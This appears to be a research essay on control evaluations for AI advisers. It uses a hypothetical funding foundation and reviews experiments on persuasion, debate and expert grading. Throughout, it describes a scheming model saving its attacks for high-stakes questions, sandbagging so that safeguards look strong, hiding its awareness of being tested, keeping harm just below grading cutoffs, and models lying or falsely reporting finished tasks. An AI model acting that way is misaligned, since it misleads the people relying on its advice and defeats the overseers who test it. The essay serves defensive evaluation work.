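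A cheaper option is to make the test judges worse than the real ones, just as the red team makes the attacker stronger. The testers could use less experienced officers, or give each officer a long run of good advice before the first attack. The foundation could also make the deployed judges more like the test judges. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missed targets, and only one worked, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback. The foundation could run similar drills, with a check to stop the money before it leaves. The bursts also increased false alarms, so the officers would probably reject more good advice.

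Even a good match won't last indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6 percent worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. Judges also differ from place to place. Akbulut and colleagues ran their manipulation experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, and the results differed enough that the researchers warn that findings from one region may not hold in another.

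### Questions worth attacking

A scheming model could give honest advice for a year and save its one attack for the largest grant. A test with only routine questions would miss the attack. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulation worked differently in public policy, finance and health, so testers can't safely assume that a result from one subject applies to another.

An average success rate can mislead even when the test includes the right questions. Suppose an attack works 2 percent of the time on 90 ordinary questions and 60 percent of the time on 10 obscure ones. An attacker that attacks all 100 succeeds 7.8 times on average, so the testers report 7.8 percent. A scheming model that attacks only the obscure questions succeeds 6 times on average, or in 60 percent of its attacks. Because 6 is less than 7.8, the reported figure is still a valid upper limit on successful attacks per question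 asked, but not on how often the model succeeds when it chooses to attack. It is also a poor guide to the damage if the obscure questions have the most money at stake.

The testers can reduce this problem by asking the foundation's staff which decisions would do the most harm if they were wrong, and reporting the results for those decisions separately. They can also let the attacker pick its targets. But the grader needs to know the right answers, and some of the most important decisions involve questions that nobody can yet answer. For those, the testers have to extrapolate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that methods that do well in their experiments may work only where the correct answers are available.

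### Successes the grader misses

If the grader in the crop test recognised only half the successful attacks, the true number would be 24 instead of the 12 it counted, and the true rate would be 12 percent. Counting a failed attack as a success raises the measured rate, so it remains a valid upper limit. A cautious grader can therefore count doubtful cases as successes. This works well when few cases are doubtful, as with the finished crop trials. When most are doubtful, the upper limit approaches 100 percent and is no longer useful.

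### Leaving intent out

A control evaluation sets aside what the model wants, so unlike many other safety tests, it doesn't assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as it would in deployment.

There is good reason to doubt that assumption. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. Models may also stop mentioning that they have recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent, but the rate at which they mentioned being tested without being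 asked fell from 11 percent to 2.3 percent.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test. It marked nearly every question from a standard multiple-choice knowledge exam, but only about 15 percent of prompts from real users. Questions with known answers, which graders need, may be among the easiest to recognise as tests. None of the methods they tried for reading the model's internal activity could reliably predict the mark. (The effect on behaviour is less settled. They also cite a study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on models' answers.)

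In a control evaluation, the red team tells the model to attack, so a model gains nothing by behaving well only when someone is watching. It could, however, attack badly on purpose to make weak safeguards look strong. Bengio and colleagues report that some models have scored lower on tests of ability when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. The red team can guard against this by using a different model of similar ability, training the attacker to succeed, or having people write some of the attacks and checking whether they work better than the model's.

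Because a control evaluation leaves intent out, its result doesn't measure how likely an attack is. According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control would require the capability to cause it, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the opportunity. A control evaluation tests the capability in a setting meant to match the deployment, and assumes the propensity.

Two models can lie at similar rates when instructed to and at very different rates when they are not. In KnownLieBench, with distrustful customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 88 percent of cases when told to and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 86 percent. With only a business incentive, Gemini lied in 9 percent and DeepSeek in 53 percent. An instructed attack would not reveal this difference, which would matter to a foundation choosing between them.

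The missing probability that the model is scheming also affects how much protection is justified. With an attack success rate of 6 percent, the upper limit is 3 successful attacks per 100 answers if the model has an even chance of scheming, but 6 per 100,000 if the chance is 1 in 1,000. Adding a second specialist might be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

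## Experiments in which an AI adviser argues for the wrong answer

The 6 percent in the crop example is invented. To get a real figure, someone has to run an experiment in which an adviser argues for an answer that the researchers know is wrong, and count how many people accept it. Researchers have run several experiments roughly like this, mostly to study persuasion or the supervision of AI rather than to test safeguards.

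These experiments measure success in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Some report how often the judge's final answer is right, combining cases of good and bad advice. Others report how often the judge adopts the adviser's answer. A few use questions with no right answer and record only whether the judge moved towards the adviser's side. An attack success rate requires the share of judges who accept a wrong answer, which for some of the studies has to be calculated from the figures they report.

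*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiments of 2023 and 2024, which are now mainly of historical interest. Michael and co-authors found that debate beat a single adviser when the advisers could read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and co-authors, also using a hidden text, found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges too. Kenton and co-authors then found that without hidden information, debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. One early result is directly relevant to attacks, because Recchia and colleagues report that judges in Khan and co-authors' experiments agreed more with a single adviser the stronger it was, and so became less accurate.

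### One adviser or two

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. In each session, the participant gave an answer and a confidence level, spent three rounds with GPT-4o, and then answered again. In some sessions one GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, and in others two argued for opposite sides.

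The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind and measured success by the judge's final accuracy. Accuracy rose from 63.2 percent to 70.1 percent with two advisers and fell from 61.4 percent to 60.0 percent with one.

A fall of 1.4 points makes the single adviser look almost harmless. But it argued for the wrong answer in about half the sessions, and the paper gives enough detail to separate the two halves:

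| Single adviser | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Argued for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The average hardly moved because two large effects cancelled out. When the adviser was wrong, the judge gave the wrong final answer in 63 percent of sessions. That is the attack success rate if every wrong final answer counts as a success, but 39 percent of these judges were already wrong before they heard any advice. The adviser's own effect is clearest in the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the adviser contradicted it. The judge kept the right answer in 49.3 percent of them.

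Oddly, the judges with mainstream views were easier to mislead. When they began with the right answer and a wrong adviser contradicted them, they kept it 39.5 percent of the time, while the sceptical judges kept it 60.9 percent of the time. A general habit of doubt among the sceptical judges might explain the difference, but the study was not designed to test this.

An honestly mistaken adviser can mislead people about as often as one that deliberately argues for the wrong answer. In the first of Recchia and colleagues' two studies, 192 people each discussed four questions on law, medicine and an invented language with GPT-3.5, which had answered one of the four incorrectly when the researchers asked it beforehand. On that question, 72 people ended up with the right answer and about 63 percent did not. The exact match with the COVID-19 study is surely a coincidence, since the questions and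 models were different, and in 20 of the 72 successes the model had switched to supporting the right answer. But the similarity suggests that much of an attacker's success may come from ordinary deference, which would also lead people to accept a model's honest mistakes.

With two advisers debating, the COVID-19 judges ended up wrong in only 30 percent of sessions, partly because debate led fewer judges to abandon a right answer. Among judges who began with the right answer but felt unsure of it, 40.7 percent abandoned it after talking to a single adviser, compared with 11.8 percent after a debate. Even among the most confident of those who began right, 26.7 percent abandoned their answer after talking to a single adviser and 13.1 percent after a debate.

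This protection depends on the second adviser. The researchers made sure that one debater argued for the truth in every session. A foundation that took both advisers from the same scheming model could not be sure that either would do so.

Carro and colleagues found a similar difference with a much newer adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but went from 51.25 to 48.75 percent after a session with a single adviser, a change small enough to be due to chance.

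The improvement is real but modest. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6 percent is not far above chance. The single-adviser result again averages over right and wrong advice, so it may hide the same two opposite effects as in the COVID-19 study.

Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8 percent to 65.3 percent by grouping people who had read a debate and counting their votes, with confident votes given more weight. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before people talked to each other and 62.2 percent afterwards. A foundation that wants a second opinion might therefore do better to collect separate votes than to hold a meeting.

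It could also act only on verdicts that its officers feel sure about. In the same research, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3 percent to 75.0 percent but discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts.

### When the judge is a model

Human checkers are slow and cost money, so a developer may want another AI model to check the adviser's answers. The evidence on how well this works seems to conflict.

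Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, most of them weaker than the debaters, and got mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 percent to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 percent to 78.9 percent, which just missed statistical significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 percent to 47.5 percent. Enlarging a panel of AI judges from three to seven did not reliably help. When every judge on a panel was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer, whether or not it was right.

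*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports more encouraging results. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote and defended a solution to each of 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge labels correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

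Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Most of the gain came from catching incorrect solutions. In the three pairs that improved, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct ones it rejected stayed roughly the same. In control evaluation terms, safety improved with little loss of usefulness. The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

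Elasky and colleagues think that for the critic to help, it must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what it says. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own when there was a critic. The researchers say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but their explanation is plausible.

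Whether the judge can check the claims also explains much of the conflict between Elasky and colleagues' results and those of Carro and colleagues. A judge can check a claim that a program fails on a particular input by working through the program, but a judge with only a transcript can do little to check a claim about American aviation policy in the 1970s and has to rely on what it already knows. Carro and colleagues suspect that their AI judges already knew most of the facts, in which case a debate would add little and might confuse them. The two papers also use different comparisons. Carro and colleagues compare the judge's answer with its own earlier answer, while Elasky and colleagues compare a judge who hears a critic with one who hears only the proposer.

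For control evaluations, the most important difference between the two studies is whether anyone was trying to mislead the judge. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always argued for a false statement because the researchers told it to. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the proposer gave the best solution it could find and the critic was free to agree, so neither had to defend a falsehood. The improvement they measured is therefore protection against honest mistakes. A scheming proposer could choose errors that are hard for a critic to find, and a scheming critic could approve them.

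### Track records and feedback

An earlier test showed that a model can steer people towards wrong business decisions. But participants in persuasion experiments have often had no experience with the adviser, whereas a programme officer who has used an assistant for a while has some idea of how reliable it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied what difference this experience makes.

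Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the adviser, usually a language model, which answer to argue for.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and it succeeded if the participant switched to its answer. Only some groups saw the correct answer after each conversation.

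The first three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 participants, all psychology students. The fourth had 263 adults recruited online, some of whom had another person as their adviser. The table shows how often the AI adviser succeeded in the fifth conversation. (In the third experiment, it leaves out groups that saw only a one-line recommendation.)

| Experiment | Feedback? | Average confidence beforehand | Adviser right every time so far | Right half the time | Never right |
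|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |

The third experiment comes closest to a control evaluation. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Every adviser argued for the wrong answer, regardless of its record, so an adviser succeeded only when a participant gave up a right answer. The researchers estimate that only about 3 percent of participants would have switched by chance. In the other three experiments, the adviser's last answer was right about half the time.

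Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four still persuaded 48 percent of participants, compared with 38 percent for one that had always been right. The difference could easily be chance, but four wrong answers in a row did not make the adviser less convincing. The same was true in the second experiment, where people were unsure about the questions and all three advisers succeeded about nine times in ten.

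With feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 21 percent, and the one that had always been right persuaded 67 percent.

Feedback is a good safeguard against an adviser that is usually wrong, but it may make things worse against a scheming model, which has every reason to give good advice until a decision worth corrupting comes along. In the third experiment, an adviser with a perfect record talked 67 percent of people out of a right answer when feedback had confirmed that record, and 38 percent when it had not. The groups were small (39 to 61 people each), and the gap was much smaller in the first two experiments, 95 percent against 90 percent, though rates that high left little room for a larger one. For someone worried about scheming, the 67 percent figure is still more relevant than the 21 percent figure.

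People without feedback could partly tell right advice from wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. Although they rejected about half of the wrong answers, they did not become warier of the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. If programme officers behave the same way, they could turn down several bad recommendations without anyone at the foundation noticing that something is wrong with the model.

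Even people who noticed a problem kept following the advice. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61 percent of them took its advice on the last question. They also couldn't tell whether it was deceiving them or making mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the likelihood of honest error at 5.7 and of deliberate misleading at 5.9. A foundation that waits for its staff to report suspected deception may therefore receive only complaints about quality.

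The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83 percent of the time and with the human advisers 65 percent of the time. In the last conversation, when the adviser argued for a false answer, GPT-5 succeeded 63 percent of the time and the human advisers 33 percent. GPT-5 had an advantage from the first conversation, before it had any track record. People seem to start out trusting an AI adviser and to lose that trust only when they see it fail.

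Several features of the experiments make the rates less useful to a red team, and some probably make the rates too low. GPT-4.5, the adviser in the first three experiments, sometimes gave up its assigned answer, nearly always when it had to defend a falsehood. It gave up in 3 percent of its conversations in the first two experiments and 8 percent in the third. Across all four experiments, AI advisers succeeded with participants who initially disagreed 8 percent of the time if they gave up and 71 percent if they did not. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, so repeating the third experiment with a newer model might well produce higher rates.

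Other features have the opposite effect. Participants didn't earn more for being right, so they had little reason to work hard at resisting. Conversation also seems to have made the adviser more persuasive. In the third experiment, groups switched 17 percent of the time when they saw only a one-line recommendation and 42 percent of the time when they had a conversation. This difference matters for any safeguard that limits conversation.

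The experiments also tested mostly attacks that used false statements. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about how well people would cope with an adviser that misleads them using only true statements.

### Influence without a right answer

Many questions people ask an assistant have no agreed answer, and two recent studies measured influence on such questions.

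The manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues is the larger, with 10,101 participants in three countries. About a third of them talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to argue for one side and use specific manipulative cues. Another third talked to the same model when it was instructed to argue for one side without deceiving, but was not told to manipulate. The rest read cards that also favoured one side. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. The study counted a success when a participant's belief or behaviour moved towards the assigned side, and compared the success rate in each AI group with the rate in the card group.

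In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when the researchers had asked for such cues, and 8.8 percent did when they had not. The two groups of participants did not differ significantly in how far their views moved, which suggests that the cues were not what changed people's minds. Both groups moved more than the people who read cards. On investments, the instruction to manipulate made the model better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing them. On supplements, only the model with that instruction reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. Some cues were associated with less persuasion.

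A red team therefore can't estimate how dangerous an adviser is by counting manipulative phrases in its answers. A safeguard that removed every such phrase might leave the attack success rate unchanged.

None of the topics had a right answer, though, so the study could not measure how many people ended up worse off. The results also depend on how persuasive the comparison cards were. The supplement cards worked unusually well, which may be one reason the model did comparatively badly on that topic.

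The second study found no effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked them to make a binding decision about how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some people first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and the rest decided without a discussion. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

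People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But the average donation was £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant.

This is reassuring about ordinary conversations with an assistant, but it provides little evidence about attacks, because nobody had told the adviser to push donations up or down. It mostly went along with the user. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. An adviser that adapts to what people already want is unlikely to change what they do, so the result is more useful as a baseline for advice from a model with no goal of its own.

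Maier and colleagues' results also give testers a reason to measure participants' decisions rather than their opinions of the adviser. Participants in that study thought highly of the AI but behaved as if they had never spoken to it. In Jones and colleagues' study, many participants did what their adviser said even though they thought poorly of it.

### Expert researchers who use an assistant for months

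Participants in these experiments were mostly students and online volunteers who spent a few minutes on each question. For an answers-only deployment, the most important case may instead be a specialist who consults the same assistant every day and acts on its advice about what to study next.

Recchia and colleagues' second study partly addresses this. They hired 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered law, surgery and Lojban, the invented language from their first study. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written.

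GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions. Participants with the list were right on 73 percent and those without it on 74 percent, so someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have done slightly better than either group. The researchers offered later participants $15 for each correct answer, but this didn't obviously help. Their accuracy was 75 percent with the list and 74 percent without it. More time, outside sources and a financial incentive were therefore not enough to make people more accurate than the adviser they were checking. However, these participants were researching unfamiliar subjects, which is the main way they differ from experts.

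Experts' knowledge should make them harder to mislead. Jones and colleagues found that an adviser arguing for a falsehood was less persuasive to people who were confident of the truth. They estimated that, across all four experiments, the adviser would persuade 82 percent of people who held the right answer with 50 percent confidence and 60 percent of those who held it with 90 percent confidence. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, but only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced", so this is very weak evidence about real experts.

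Expertise also offers only limited help with research advice. An agronomist who can't be fooled about the nitrogen cycle may still have no firm view on which of two new trials will turn out better, because nobody does. On that question, the agronomist may be more like the unsure students in the first two experiments than the confident ones in the third.

The finding about feedback seems the most likely to carry over, at least in direction. A researcher finds out quickly that some advice is bad, for example when a suggested program crashes or a reference turns out not to exist. Feedback on the choice of a research direction may take years, and even then it may be unclear whether the advice was bad or the experiment unlucky. An assistant that earns trust on questions the researcher can check can therefore also be believed on questions the researcher can't check. This is close to the situation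 in which Jones and colleagues' adviser persuaded 67 percent, although a specialist with colleagues to consult and a reputation to protect might well be persuaded less often.

Five conversations in one sitting can't show how months of use would affect people. If people start with too much trust and lose it as they see mistakes, long-term users should become more careful. But users who see few mistakes have little reason to change, and habit or lack of time could make them check less. Recchia and colleagues had freelancers work on the task for weeks, but their study doesn't settle this because they measured accuracy at the end of each question, not how trust developed.

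The form of the questions is another obstacle. In all of these experiments with human judges and known answers, people chose between two options, one of which was right. When a researcher asks an assistant what to try next, the assistant supplies the options as well as the arguments, and the options may not include a good one. Even a researcher who sees through every weak argument can only choose among experiments that somebody has thought of.

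## Why answers are harder to score than sabotaged code

The studies that produced clear success rates all used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Graders of sabotaged code usually know what to look for too. If the red team planted a fault in a bank's loan program, the grader knows where it is and can watch the program overcharge a customer. But when the question is what a foundation should fund next, the grader has no known answer to check the response against.

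### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an attempt meets them. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

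A fuzzy task can still be easy to grade. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, which they call hard to supervise. Adding more graders does not solve this problem, because a majority vote usually corrects occasional, independent mistakes but not a mistaken belief that all the graders share. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and polling more of them would not have revealed the error.

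Unlike the loan program, which is a crisp task, choosing between two crop trials is fuzzy and probably hard to supervise, so the testers have to find a version of the question with a known answer.

### Questions with a hidden answer

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to get an answer key. The first is to use questions that are easy for an expert and hard for everyone else. For example, an agronomist could write the answer key on soil chemistry, and a programme officer who studied history could act as the judge. The second is to use research that finished after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have read the result. The crop test uses the second method. In 2026, Anthropic researchers tried a control evaluation on written research proposals, with a grader that had seen the original paper.

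An expert's answer key covers only what experts already know, so it measures how easily a model can fool someone who knows less than an available expert. If the foundation's officers are the best agronomists in the country, no one else knows enough to write a key that would test them.

Finished research avoids this problem but is scarce and awkward to use. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, with ten problems from research whose solutions had never appeared online, and kept the solutions encrypted until the deadline. AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI tried the problems with a newer model and thought at least six of its proofs were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least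 one of the six.

Models have since solved much harder problems, so the scores are out of date, but marking the proofs would take just as much work today. The experts had the solutions but still had to read every proof, because a correct proof can use a different approach from the one in the answer key. The conditions were also hard to control. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that the process was not as clean as in a properly controlled evaluation. The ten problems are also much less useful as a test now, because later models may have trained on the published solutions.

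Results also exist only for questions that somebody chose to study. The crop test needs two completed trials that the foundation could plausibly have chosen between. If the attacking model invents a third trial instead, the grader has no result to consult.

### Asking experts to grade

When there is no hidden answer, the obvious alternative is to ask experts whether the advice was good. Medical journals have planted faults to test how well experts find them.

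In one trial, researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of scientific publishing. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* gives the average as 2.6.

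A typical reviewer therefore missed about two-thirds of the major errors. This figure may be slightly unfair to reviewers, since one who has found two fatal flaws may see no reason to list the rest. But reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Training and mentoring schemes for reviewers have had little effect, according to *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*, and one study found that reviewers got worse over time.

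The *BMJ* trial is very close to a control evaluation. Someone hides faults, a judge looks for them, and the organisers can count the misses because they know where the faults are. However, this works only for faults that someone can write into a paper. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a pilot trial for junior doctors in which each manuscript contained ten planted errors concerning statistics, research methods and reporting guidelines. The foundation's bad adviser would lead to flawless papers on questions that were never worth asking, and such papers would contain no planted errors for a judge to find.

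In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether experts can judge which research ideas are worth pursuing. They took 43 ideas for research on language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers had already scored the written ideas in an earlier study. They then randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Finally, 58 expert reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing whether each idea came from a person or an AI.

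The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, but lower afterwards. With only 43 ideas, the final differences between the two groups could be due to chance. But the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

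An idea's score as a proposal was mostly a weak predictor of its score after someone had carried it out. For the AI ideas, excitement scores before and after execution were negatively correlated.

The written comments suggest why. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

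The AI agent used a model from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current models, but experts probably still find it hard to judge a proposal by reading it. Nobody in this study was trying to deceive them. An attacker who wanted to waste the foundation's money could look for ideas that sound promising but would fail in practice, and a grader who only read the proposals might approve them for the same reasons as the programme officer.

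Carrying out the ideas is a better test, but it is expensive. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours, or roughly $114,000 at the study's pay rates, excluding computing and reviews.

A cheaper option is to ask the people who know the subject best. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, gave scientists three AI-written follow-ups to one of their own papers and compared their verdicts with the benchmark's own grading, which uses criteria written beforehand. The scientists and the benchmark agreed 100 percent of the time on whether the follow-up went in the right direction, 80 percent of the time on its main weaknesses, and 69 percent of the time on its quality and impact, which a funder cares about most. The last figure is uncertain, with a range of 54 to 83 percent, but the pattern is what we would expect from the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks.

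### Honest advisers are also wrong

Programs contain accidental bugs as well as planted ones, but a grader who knows which bug the red team planted can count that one and ignore the others. Bad advice is harder to attribute to sabotage, because an honest adviser would sometimes recommend the seed trial too.

The best remedy is to repeat the test with the same model instructed to give its best advice, and compare the results. Suppose officers fund the worse trial in 30 percent of decisions when the model is attacking and in 22 percent when it is trying to help. The attack accounts for the difference of 8 percentage points.

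The comparison requires about 470 decisions of each kind to have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 30 and 22 percent. By contrast, a single run of the loan program is enough to reveal the planted fault.

Comparing the two rates also assumes that the model does its best when testers ask it to act as the honest adviser. If the model is scheming, it may hold back, which would bring the rates closer together and make the attack look less harmful than it is. Testers could use another developer's model as the honest adviser, but then some of the difference may come from one model being better at the job.

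Bowkis and colleagues argue that honest mistakes may also become very hard to see. Even if no model is scheming, they argue, errors in AI research will be concentrated where reviewers miss them. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

Suppose a model's work contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones, for a total of 50. If training then eliminates every error they caught, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. The work now has half as many errors, but equally good reviewers would catch only about 9 of them, so the share that reviewers miss rises from 50 percent to 82 percent.

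Bowkis and colleagues expect other features of AI research to make this worse. A model's mistakes may not resemble human ones. For instance, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. Copies of one model also share training, so ten papers by ten copies may rest on the same mistaken assumption and appear to confirm each other. Even if each paper were sound given its stated uncertainty, a reader who treated them as independent evidence would be far too confident.

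This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The planted-error trials support the premise that expert reviewers miss many errors, but not the claim that training makes the remaining errors harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible programming tasks in 29 percent of samples. Those lies were easy to count because the testers knew that nobody could finish the tasks.

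If the argument is right, a grader who relies on expert review will miss many successful attacks and many honest errors. The difference between the attacking adviser and the honest one could then look small even when the attack does serious damage.

### Advice that is slightly worse

The loan program either charges the correct amount or it doesn't, but advice can be slightly worse than it should be, so a grader who marks it only as good or bad has to choose a cutoff. An attacker can keep the damage just below that cutoff. If the testers count an attack only when the foundation loses at least 10 percent of the findings it could have had, a model that causes a 9 percent loss every time has an attack success rate of zero.

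The testers can avoid setting a cutoff for success by ranking several finished trials and recording how far the chosen one falls short of the best. Suppose five trials produced 40, 36, 20, 10 and 2 useful findings. Choosing the second-best trial gives 10 percent fewer findings than the best, and choosing the worst gives 95 percent fewer. The testers can report the average shortfall next to the success rate. Where there is nothing to count, they can ask graders which of two pieces of advice is better instead of having them score each one out of 10.

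Scoring an answer by counting its findings gives a minor fact about fertiliser the same weight as a wheat that survives drought. Judging which of two answers is better doesn't measure how much better it is.

Ordinary variation in expert scores also makes small differences in quality hard to detect. In Si and colleagues' reviews of the finished projects, human ideas scored about 0.6 points higher overall than AI ideas. Individual scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, partly because the projects varied in quality and partly because reviewers differ. A grader who sees one answer at a time has little chance of noticing that it is 5 percent worse than it should be. But a 5 percent loss on each of 200 equally valuable decisions adds up to the full value of ten decisions.

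### Harm that depends on later decisions

Bad advice does no harm until somebody acts on it, and the consequences may take years to appear, whereas faulty loan software does damage as soon as the bank runs it. Carlsmith describes the same difficulty in training an AI to devise business strategies in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Profit is a clear measure of a strategy, but it can take a long time to find out, and each strategy provides only one data point.

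Testers can shorten the wait by simulating the decision, as the crop test does with its finished trials.

A simulation can overstate the harm because it leaves out what would have happened next. For example, a real field team might notice within a month that the seeds were failing and change the plan. The simulation can also understate the harm, since other foundations might follow the first one's lead and fund seeds too.

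Si and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much people adjust a plan as they carry it out. The researchers who executed the ideas made about three changes to each, mostly to details such as datasets and metrics, even though the rules forbade substantial changes to the proposed method. A team without that rule could have repaired more of the weak ideas, or dropped them.

### Advice that nobody can safely test

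Testers can run sabotaged code on an isolated machine, where it can't hurt anyone. Some advice can't be tested this way. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient is the most direct way to find out whether it works, but the patient may die if it doesn't. An experiment in a petri dish is safe but may be a poor guide to what happens in a body.

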